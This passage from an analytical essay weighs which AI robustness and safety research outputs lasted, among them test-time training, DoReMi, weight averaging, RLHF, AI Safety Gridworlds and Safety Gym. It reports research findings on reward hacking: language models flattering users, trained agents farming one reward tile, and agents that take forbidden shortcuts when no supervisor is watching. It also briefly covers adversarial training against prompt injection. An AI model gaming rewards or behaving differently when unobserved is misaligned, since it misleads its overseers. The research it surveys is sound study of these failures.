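4. The original weights return before the next picture. In an online version, the changes stay and each picture adds one more step.

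When fog makes a picture's orientation hard to predict, training the model to predict it may also adapt the shared layers to fog. On the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, the online version more than tripled accuracy for many corruption types and lost only 0.1 points on clean pictures. But it was tested on thousands of pictures in a row with the same corruption, which is unusually favorable for adaptation. The version that adapts to one picture at a time had a smaller effect on a set of video frames, raising accuracy from 42.4% to 45.2%.

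Five years later, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. Its main test was ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives two to seven examples of an input grid and its output, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Akyürek and colleagues hid one example at a time and trained the model to predict it from the others. They enlarged this training set by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, and trained a separate set of add-on weights for each puzzle.

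A model with eight billion parameters solved 53.0% of the public validation puzzles this way. Combining it with a system that writes programs raised the score to 61.9%, about average human performance. In tests on 80 puzzles with a smaller model, test-time training raised the number solved about sixfold, but without the flips and other transformations it solved fewer than half as many. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, it raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Unlike Sun and colleagues' method, it needs no substitute task like rotation, because a puzzle's examples come with correct answers.

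The same idea also became a way to read long texts. A standard Transformer compares each new token (a word or piece of a word) with all the earlier ones, so the cost per token grows with the length of the text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced this growing record with a small model of fixed size, which trains on the text as it arrives. For each token xₜ, its weights W change by

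Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

where ℓ measures how badly the small model reconstructs the token from partial information, ∇ℓ is the gradient of that error, and η is the step size. Networks with these layers kept improving with longer texts, whereas Mamba, a rival design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. The largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the more powerful versions were slow to run.

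In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) scaled a related method to three billion parameters. At 128,000 tokens, their model processed text 2.7 times faster than a Transformer with full attention and predicted the next token slightly better. It was much worse at recalling details, finding a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Training was also 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most training. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) applies the 2024 layers to video.

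In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues trained a language model on one unsolved problem at a time. The model made 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and reinforcement learning favoured the best attempts. Each problem cost around $500. The method lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced graphics chip code that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

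There is good evidence that these uses descend from the robustness work. Yu Sun, the first author of the 2019 paper, also led the 2024 work on sequence layers and the 2025 project, and was a core contributor to the 2026 project. Akyürek and colleagues, a separate group at MIT, cite the 2019 paper as an earlier form of their method. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), which cites both papers, shows that researchers were still studying this use in October 2026.

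But the general idea came from outside robustness research. Tandon and colleagues trace it to locally weighted regression, a 1970s method that fits a new model to the training examples nearest each test case. Language researchers also had dynamic evaluation, which updates a model on the text it is processing. They might have developed something similar without Sun's work on corrupted images, though probably in a different way.

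### Group DRO and the mix of training data

Group DRO, which gives more weight to the domains where a network does worst, never reliably beat ordinary training on new domains, but it turned out to be useful for a different problem: deciding how much of a language model's training text should come from each source, such as Wikipedia, books or computer code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used it as follows:

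1. Train a small reference model on a default mix of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO. At each step, calculate its excess loss on each source, meaning how much worse it predicts the text than the reference model does, and give more weight to sources with a high excess loss.
3. Average the weights over the whole run and train a large model on text mixed in those proportions.

Using excess loss prevents a source from gaining weight only because its text is hard for any model to predict. If λᵢ is the excess loss on source i and αᵢ is its weight, then, apart from a little smoothing, the update is

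new αᵢ = αᵢ exp(ηλᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ αⱼ exp(ηλⱼ)

Suppose two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1. With η = 1, one update changes their weights to about 0.57 and 0.43.

Xie and colleagues tested this with two small models of 280 million parameters each on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. The method raised the share of one large web collection from 11% to 61%. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix was on average 6.5 points more accurate across five question-answering and text-completion tasks than one trained on the default mix, and it matched that model's accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computing as training the large one. The new mix depended on the size of the small models, and when they had one billion parameters, most of the extra weight went to a different web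 collection.

Xie and colleagues took DoReMi's optimiser directly from group DRO, as they acknowledged, and Percy Liang of the WILDS team was a co-author. Group DRO was meant to produce a robust model by changing the weights on groups of data during training, but DoReMi uses the method to find those weights and then discards the model.

By 2026 researchers were still working on how to choose a data mix, but DoReMi, which applied group DRO to the problem, was mainly a point of comparison. *CausalMix* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *RegMix-D* (2026) builds on RegMix, a rival method that trains many small models on different mixes and fits a regression to predict which mix will work best. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used the regression approach to develop Olmo 3, an open language model, and cites an earlier analysis that found DoReMi's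 update rule suboptimal. According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), many projects still start with simpler rules, such as sampling each source in proportion to its size.

### Averaging the weights of two models

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its ImageNet accuracy but lowers its accuracy on drawings and other unfamiliar pictures. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that averaging the two versions of the network avoids much of this trade-off. If θ₀ is the list of the zero-shot model's weights and θ₁ is the fine-tuned model's, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

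θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

with a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.2 in the zero-shot model and 0.6 in the fine-tuned one becomes 0.4 at α = 0.5. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either original.

When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their scores for each class. The invented scores below show how the averaged model can beat both. Both pictures show lemons, and each model mistakes a different one for an orange.

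| Picture | Zero-shot scores (lemon, orange) | Fine-tuned scores | Average at α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sketch of a lemon | 6, 3 | 4, 5 | 5, 4 |
| Photograph of a lemon | 4, 5 | 7, 3 | 5.5, 4 |

The average is right both times because each model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Real models don't always behave this way, but Wortsman and colleagues found that the two kinds of model tended to complement each other.

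The table below gives the reported accuracies of the best version of CLIP at the two ends of the scale, with only the final layer fine-tuned.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of five shifted sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot (α = 0) | 76.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuned (α = 1) | 85.4% | 84.2% | 57.4% | 71.8% |

Between these two ends, the trade-off is much less severe. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network and then averaged its weights with the original ones, accuracy on the shifted sets was 4 to 6 points higher than with earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy was 1.6 points higher. An α of 0.5 was close to the best choice in many experiments. On WILDS, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on unfamiliar satellite images and by 6.2 points on images from unfamiliar wildlife cameras.

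The following year, much the same team published *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which averaged many fine-tuned models instead of two. They fine-tuned a smaller CLIP network 72 times with different settings. A uniform soup averages all 72 models. A greedy soup starts with the best model and adds others one at a time, keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images doesn't fall.

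| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |

The uniform soup lost 0.4 points on ImageNet and gained 3.6 on the shifted sets, while the greedy soup improved on both. Soups also improved some text classifiers, and by then the aim was general accuracy as much as robustness. Developers of large language models soon adopted the technique. Meta averaged differently trained versions of Llama 3 in 2024, citing the soups paper, and Cohere used model merging to build Command A in 2025.

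Weight averaging is nevertheless a doubtful example of a method that remained useful after the shift to large-scale pretraining. Researchers in optimisation had averaged solutions for decades, and WiSE-FT was designed for CLIP, so it came after the shift. It also depends on pretraining. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a network no better than an untrained one, but two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are often similar enough to average. The older robustness test sets had a clearer role, because researchers used them to identify the problem that WiSE-FT solved and to measure the improvement.

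### Adversarial training of language models

Instead of looking for small alterations to pictures, developers who use adversarial training on a language model look for prompts that produce harmful answers, then train the model to refuse them. Finding such prompts automatically is harder than attacking a picture, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. People or other language models therefore write many of the prompts.

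In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, while contractors looked for injuries it missed. Adversarial training increased the time a contractor needed to find a failure from 20 minutes to 44, though contractors still found them. It did not make the classifier worse on ordinary text, whereas image models lost much of their ordinary accuracy when trained this way.

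In 2025, Google used adversarial training to make Gemini 2.5 less likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents. It trained the model on automatically generated attacks. As with image models, a model trained this way can learn to resist the attacks in its training data and still fail on new ones. Adaptive attacks like those of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues are therefore a better test than familiar ones.

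The purpose of adversarial training changed less than that of the other techniques. It was always meant to resist an attacker, and only the kind of attack is new. The influence of image research on it is also harder to measure. Its name and mathematical framing come from that research, but training a model on the inputs it gets wrong is obvious enough that language-model developers could have arrived at it by fixing the failures their users reported.

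### Adapting CLIP to unfamiliar pictures

Some researchers still use test-time methods for their original purpose. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 of them on the same CLIP network with shared code. It tested this pretrained model with and without each method, so its results can show whether pretraining made the methods redundant. The natural shifts below are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

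| Method | What changes at test time | Natural shifts | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPT | The text prompt | 59.9% | 25.6% |
| TPS | The vector for each class name | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| DoTA | Running statistics of the test pictures | 62.5% | 25.8% |
| DeYO | The layers that rescale the network's signals | 57.9% | 35.0% |

Adaptation can help a pretrained model, but the best method depends on the shift. DeYO added more than nine points on corruptions and less than one on natural shifts, while TPS added two points on corruptions and nearly six on natural shifts. In the main comparison, seven of the 23 methods did worse than unmodified CLIP on corruptions, and two of those had accuracies below 5%. Someone who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect could easily choose a method that does harm.

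TPT and TPS make many altered copies of a test picture, keep the ones on which CLIP is most confident, and adjust the model to make its predictions on them more certain. Huang and colleagues found that the copies mattered more than the adjustment. With one training step, using more copies added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Raising the number of steps from one to 20 improved TPT by about four points but took 15 times as long. Many of these methods make their copies with AugMix, so they still use part of an older robustness method, although Huang and colleagues found that simple random crops were sometimes better.

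They also found that keeping changes to the model from one picture to the next is risky. Without resets, TPT's accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 pictures, because early mistakes altered the model and led to more mistakes. Sun and colleagues' online method had not collapsed, but it used a different task and was given one type of corruption at a time. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *MoETTA* that a strong recent method fell from 71.3% to 65.9% when different corruptions were mixed together. They built a harder mixed test from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, which gave the old sets another use.

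A larger pretrained model still helps more than any of these methods. The best version of CLIP, with no adaptation, averages 74.1% on the same four natural shifts, 11 points above the smaller network with TPS. It takes more compute to run. It can be adapted too, but the benefit may be smaller, since the method in *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* improved the smaller network by 9.8 points on ImageNet variants and a larger one by 5.7.

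### General techniques and particular recipes

These cases show that methods can survive an upheaval, though what lasted was usually a general operation, such as training on the test input or giving more weight to the sources with the highest loss. These operations need only a loss and adjustable weights, so they can be applied to language models as well as image classifiers. The specific recipes fared worse. Akyürek and colleagues did not need rotated photographs, and DoReMi does not need the robust classifier that group DRO was designed to produce. DeepAugment's way of distorting pictures has no obvious equivalent for text.

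The four techniques were also selected from the successes, much like ImageNet among datasets. Group DRO was one of nine algorithms that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retested in 2020. IRM attracted at least as much interest but has no comparable second use among the cases here. Several of the successful operations predate robustness research, so the field deserves more credit for developing and passing them on than for inventing them.

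Even so, counting only the methods people still use by name would underestimate the lasting value of methods. ImageNet-R has the same pictures and labels as in 2020, so its continued use is easy to see in a results table. Readers would notice Group DRO's role in DoReMi only if they read how the algorithm works. A researcher in 2020 would have been right to expect the exact training recipe to become obsolete, but parts of it were still useful later.

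## Which outputs lasted in other lines of safety research, and why

In 2017 Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind helped create a training method and a benchmark. The method, learning from human preferences, came out in June, and the benchmark, AI Safety Gridworlds, in November. Both concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Developers went on to use the method to train chatbots, while the gridworlds have only a small following among researchers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if benchmarks generally outlast methods.

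### Learning from human preferences

People can easily recognise a good backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on tasks like this by asking people to compare examples:

1. The agent plays a video game or controls a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
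3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. The agent trains to get as much predicted reward as possible, while people continue to compare new clips.

If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips, it puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

exp(r₁) ÷ [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

With totals of 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. The formula dates from 1952, and other researchers had already trained agents from preferences on simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep networks and little human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons.

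Developers of language models applied the same approach to text by asking people to compare written answers instead of video clips, and the method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many details changed. The 2017 agents were trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, and their reward model scored every step of a clip, whereas a language model usually gets a single reward at the end of its answer. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model.

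The method is widely used but still unreliable. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gives flattery by some OpenAI chat models as an example. Christiano and colleagues had met the same problem in 2017 and found that collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent it.

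### AI Safety Gridworlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that ImageNet had sped up research on image recognition and that AI safety had no comparable set of tests. They built small grids, of at most ten cells by ten, in which an agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal. Each grid gives the agent a reward and keeps a hidden score of how well it does what the designers actually want.

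In one grid, the shortest path crosses a tile that brings a punishment only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The hidden score deducts the punishment either way, so an agent that takes the shortcut when the supervisor is absent gets a high reward and a low hidden score. Leike and colleagues tested two agents, which learned to collect the visible reward but did poorly on hidden scores that differed from it. This was expected, since neither agent was designed to deal with the problem.

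Çağatan and Zhao gave the grids to language models as text. In the supervisor grid, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward but only 13.4 on the hidden score. They also trained small Qwen2.5 models directly on the visible reward. In Boat Race, where the agent should complete laps of a track, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached about 22 points of visible reward with a hidden score near zero. These models had learned to step back and forth over a single rewarding tile.

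These scores are hard to interpret because a model can fail just by not knowing what to do. Çağatan and Zhao left the goal out of their prompts, partly because the models might have read about the gridworlds in training. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score on Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They stress that this is still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told, but the instruction closed more than half of the gap.

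High scores can mislead too. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on a grid that tests whether an agent interferes with its own off switch, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect. All these models are also much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) turns five of the grids into workplace tasks with the same reward structure. A grid about irreversible side effects becomes a database migration, in which the agent can change the database gradually or replace it permanently. Boat Race becomes a support desk where an agent can game the figures for resolved tickets. The idea of scoring an agent on something it can't see may matter more in future than the grids.

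### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated rooms that a robot must cross without running into hazards. Its 18 standard environments combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The agent must maximise its reward for the task while keeping its average score on a separate measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit.

OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the developer fixes the fine in advance, reckless driving may still be profitable. The developer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training algorithm raise the fine until the car meets that rate. Algorithms that adjust a penalty this way are called Lagrangian methods.

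Tests on the benchmark soon corrected an earlier result. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei found that Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more complex method that Achiam had helped devise.

Safety Gym depended on software whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite without that software, kept the three robots and added new tasks. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) adapted some of those tasks for graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. It also compared seven safe-learning methods and found that none was best on every task.

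Researchers were still using these tasks in late 2026. *CORMA* (October 2026) tests agents on the button, goal and push tasks that date from 2019. *CSPO* (2026) uses nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks and includes the 2019 Lagrangian method among its baselines. But papers don't always use the same cost limit or room layout, so an agent that counts as safe in one paper could count as unsafe in another. The cost limit is 10 in *SHAPO* (2026), which uses the original suite, 25 in *CRAX*, and 40 in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (November 2026) replaces the random room layouts with a fixed one.

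### TruthfulQA and the comparison

TruthfulQA, from 2021, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. It is an example of a benchmark that people use while disagreeing about what it measures. It was made for large pretrained language models, so it isn't evidence of whether a benchmark stays useful after such models arrive.

In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration and honesty, so a model can become more truthful simply by knowing more. On this view, a higher TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of progress on safety, though the score may still help a developer estimate how often a chatbot repeats misconceptions. HELM included TruthfulQA in 2022, but HELM Lite left it out a year later.

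| Output | Continued use | Continued validity | Descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from human preferences (method, 2017) | Widespread in language-model training | Partial, since models can exploit the reward model | Strong, including versions without a reward model |
| AI Safety Gridworlds (benchmark, 2017) | Limited, now partly with language models | Doubtful when the model doesn't know the task | Workplace tasks with the same reward structure |
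| Safety Gym (benchmark, 2019) | Regular in research on safe reinforcement learning | Good for comparing algorithms under the same cost limit | Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX |
| Lagrangian methods (method, older than Safety Gym) | Regular as a baseline | Good in simulation, though no method wins everywhere | Safety training for language models |
| TruthfulQA (benchmark, 2021) | Dropped from HELM's successor | Disputed as a measure of safety | No clear case |

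The two methods did at least as well as the three benchmarks, which counts against treating the general claim as a rule. It doesn't reverse the claim, because five well-known cases are not a fair sample.

### The forecast about reinforcement learning

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside warned that an upheaval in reinforcement learning could make the field's safety methods obsolete. They gave several reasons to expect one. Reinforcement learning needed a lot of tuning, and large-scale models had not yet transformed it as they had language processing. It also often relied on simplifying assumptions, such as that an agent needs to know only the current state and not the history behind it.

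Large models changed reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Zhao describe how developers now use it to train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program can check. The algorithm in their experiments compares several attempts at the same task and doesn't need the separately trained value network that many older algorithms used to estimate future reward. Reinforcement learning in simulated robotics changed less, at least in the safety literature, where the Lagrangian method from 2019 is still a standard baseline.

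The warning about safety methods has held up less well. Learning from human preferences was already moving to language models when Hendrycks and Woodside wrote, and OpenAI had used it to train InstructGPT earlier that year. Constrained reinforcement learning moved to language models later. Ray and colleagues had argued in 2019 that developers could learn costs as well as rewards from human data, and OpenAI listed combining the two methods as an open problem. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) combined them for language models. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Some of the same researchers had built Safety-Gymnasium.

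For an answer with helpfulness r and harm c, the training objective is the average of

r − λ(c − d)

where d is the limit on harm and λ is the adjustable penalty. Suppose that d is 0. One answer has r = 3 and c = 1, and a more cautious one has r = 2 and c = −0.5. With λ = 0.5, the first scores 2.5 and the second 2.25, so training favours the more harmful answer. If average harm is above the limit, λ rises. At λ = 2 the scores are 1 and 3, and training favours the cautious answer. This is the same adjustment as the collision fine in the example of the self-driving car.

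Other researchers have built on this formulation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical test that a trained model must pass. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer. These papers are good evidence that the formulation influenced later research but weak evidence that it is used in practice, since the experiments in the first paper used models with only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. An obstacle may be that the original approach requires three trained models and a lot of memory and computing, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out.

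Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, is one safety method that faded. Hendrycks noted in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021 that researchers were neglecting it, although it had once been very popular, and suggested that progress had been too hard. If so, it faded for a different reason from the one in the forecast.

Hendrycks also argued there that researchers could often study safety better outside gridworlds and MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Safety Gym uses. That was reasonable advice for someone who wanted to influence language models quickly, but the methods that reached them came partly from such simplified settings. Christiano and colleagues, for example, tested preference learning on Atari games and MuJoCo robots.

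### Possible causes of survival

How long a research output lasts seems to depend more on what it requires from a model than on whether it is a benchmark or a method. It should also last longer if it doesn't depend on how developers train their models, which is true of both the gridworlds and Safety Gym. Gridworld scores depend only on which moves an agent makes, and a language model can choose moves as easily as the agents of 2017 did. Safety Gym's robots, however, need a continuous stream of motor commands, which a chatbot doesn't normally produce. This may be why researchers adapted the gridworlds for language models while Safety Gym stayed within robotics. Preference learning is a training method, yet it transferred more easily than either benchmark because people can compare almost any two model outputs.

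Outputs also last better when they are easy and quick to use. The Center for AI Safety warns in its advice on devising metrics that researchers may give up on a benchmark with awkward software. The history of Safety Gym supports this, because Ji and colleagues made installation easier and Tomilin and colleagues made training faster. But the gridworlds are easy to run and still have few users, and people will pay for an expensive method if it is useful enough. Preference learning needs human judges, and companies had a commercial reason to pay for them. Hendrycks says that training on preferences can amount to "business alignment", since customers tend to prefer smarter models. Most accounts of why safety research lasts leave out commercial value, which may explain more of preference learning's success than any technical property.

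The evidence that a clear score helps a benchmark last is mixed. The Center for AI Safety recommends that benchmarks report as few numbers as possible, ideally one. Safety Gym reports three: the final reward, the final cost and the average cost over training. It lasted anyway, perhaps because a single number would have hidden the trade-off that researchers wanted to study. TruthfulQA has a simple score, which makes it easy to use but doesn't establish what the benchmark measures.

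A benchmark also has to leave models room to improve. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests that leading models should score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark comes out, and calls a benchmark dead if they already score 80%. It also quotes Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming benchmark and recommends questions so hard that a model could become three times better and still score zero. But researchers can't tell from such a test whether they are getting closer. The Center for AI Safety advises benchmark makers to show that a new method can already make some progress. Safety Gym and CRAX address both concerns with several levels of difficulty, so researchers can start with easy tasks and still have hard ones left.

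The last candidate explanation for why an output lasts is that it addresses a problem larger models don't solve by themselves. Hendrycks favours honesty over truthfulness as a research goal partly because there is little evidence that honesty improves with general ability. The gridworlds give some support. In the supervisor grid, the trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters reached a hidden score of about 10 in two of three runs, and those with 14 billion reached about 25. The visible reward was about 15 points higher than the hidden score at both sizes, so larger models behaved better without closing the gap. On a grid that only requires the agent to avoid water, every larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training scored close to the maximum. The parts of the suite that remain useful are mostly those where the reward differs from the intended goal.

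No single property explains all five cases. The two properties that fit best are that an output required little of the model and that people continued to need it, but someone choosing properties after seeing the results can always find a few that fit. A better test would be to rate new outputs on these properties now and check in ten years which ones people still use.

### Whether a benchmark should change

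The Center for AI Safety argues that people should design benchmarks that never need updating, because frequent changes make old and new scores hard to compare. This suited the vision test sets in their first years. ImageNet-R's fixed images allowed researchers to compare a network trained with data augmentation in 2020 with a pretrained model from 2025. But fixed images and questions also end up in training data, and scores that look comparable can then measure different things.

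Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the opposite advice after studying 60 language-model benchmarks. They recommend regular updates, hidden questions that change over time, and a plan for retiring a benchmark. They measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

saturation = exp[−(gap ÷ uncertainty)²]

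The result is near 1 when the models are too close to tell apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that larger test sets were less saturated, but this follows partly from their formula. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, saturation is 0.90 for a test with 2,500 questions and 0.82 for one with 10,000, only because the estimated uncertainty is smaller. Using larger tests is still sound advice, since they can detect smaller differences. The Center for AI Safety recommends at least a few thousand examples for the same reason.

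Keeping questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The result is also consistent with keeping questions private to prevent memorisation, since models can still saturate a benchmark by becoming good at the task.

The two sets of advice conflict less if the procedure stays fixed while the questions change. Safety Gym generates a new room layout for every episode, so an agent can't memorise one route, but the rules for generating rooms are the same as in 2019. The Center for AI Safety warns that randomly generated examples can be less varied than they look, because changing one number in a template adds only one kind of variation. For written questions, people can write a new set to the same specification, as was done for GSM1k, though this costs more.

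Simulators also need maintenance. A simulated robot from 2019 may not run on a current computer, while a folder of labelled images from that year still works. Ji and colleagues had to update Safety Gym's software to keep its tasks usable. Vision benchmarks may seem durable partly because image files are simple.

### Forgotten benchmarks and shared credit

Most benchmarks never become well known. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* compares datasets whose first recorded results date from 2018. Researchers used the most popular 22% of language datasets in as many papers as the rest combined, and the same was true of the most popular 21% of vision datasets. *DataFinder* (2023) also found that, in every field it covers, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular.

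Many benchmarks also have short records. According to *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), only 1,935 of 3,765 language and vision benchmarks, or 51%, have results from three or more points in time. Some of the others may have been new at the time of the count. But the total includes only benchmarks with at least one reported result, so it leaves out those that nobody used.

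Studies of current use can easily make datasets seem to last better than they do. *Characterizing Datasets for LLM-based Requirements Engineering* (2025) covers research that uses language models to work out what a piece of software should do. Up to 12 of the datasets, or 19.4%, were older than the recent boom in language models. This shows that old datasets can be put to new uses, but not how many disappeared. Akhtar and colleagues' sample has the same limitation, because they deliberately chose benchmarks in active use. None of these studies also tracks methods, so they can't show whether datasets outlasted methods from the same years.

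Benchmarks that lasted did so partly because of work on methods. Ray and colleagues ran ordinary algorithms on Safety Gym to show that an agent could do the task well and still be unsafe. Without that demonstration, researchers would have had little reason to use the suite. The team then needed existing safety methods to show that better behaviour was possible. Work on Constrained Policy Optimization had also shown Ray's co-author Achiam how hard it was to compare such methods. Similarly, in vision research, Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to test a training method that few people now remember. If funders had refused to pay for methods that were likely to become obsolete, they might have got fewer good benchmarks.

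An output can also be used in research without reducing risk. In 2019 OpenAI hoped that developers would use measures like Safety Gym to assess their systems, and that governments might use them to set standards. The 2026 papers that use Safety Gym's tasks mostly propose new algorithms and test them in simulation. Their citations show that the suite is useful to researchers, but not that any real robot is safer. The same caution applies to preference learning, which helps make chatbots helpful and less likely to give harmful answers, but also contributed to flattery and made more capable products easier to sell. Better evidence of reduced risk would be a release that a developer delayed because of a bad score, or a type of accident that became rarer after a method came into use.

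### Funding benchmarks and funding methods

The best argument for funding benchmarks is that one team's work can inform many others, including teams whose methods don't exist yet. A benchmark can also save money by showing that a popular method doesn't work, as Safety Gym did for Constrained Policy Optimization and DomainBed did for much of domain generalisation. Because use is concentrated in a few benchmarks, a funder should expect most to have little effect and should support several. More money for each one may not help much. The Center for AI Safety says the hard part is finding a good idea and turning it into a measurement, while collecting the data is mostly routine.

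Additional money would probably be better spent maintaining benchmarks that people already use than creating new ones that they may ignore, though maintenance is less likely to lead to a well-known paper. Safety Gym's software went out of date within a few years, and HELM now depends on volunteers.

Methods deserve funding because measuring a problem doesn't solve it. The gridworlds showed in 2017 that agents pursue the reward they are given instead of the goal their designers intended, and in 2026 small language models still did so after training. Hendrycks argued more broadly in the Alignment Newsletter that safe systems would require many small improvements, which only a much larger research community could produce. He added that a larger community would make safety methods cheaper and more likely to be adopted. Developing a method that becomes obsolete may still train people who later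 work on something more useful.

These cases support funding benchmarks in some situations and methods in others. When it is unclear what kind of AI system will come next, a test that scores only behaviour is a better investment than a method designed for one kind of network, provided the grant covers several years of upkeep. When a good test already exists and every system fails it, another test adds little, and the money should go to methods. Funders can then ask applicants which part of a proposed method would still work if the model, the training algorithm and the type of data all changed. For preference learning in 2017, that part would have been comparing two outputs and training a reward model on the comparisons, which is roughly what lasted.
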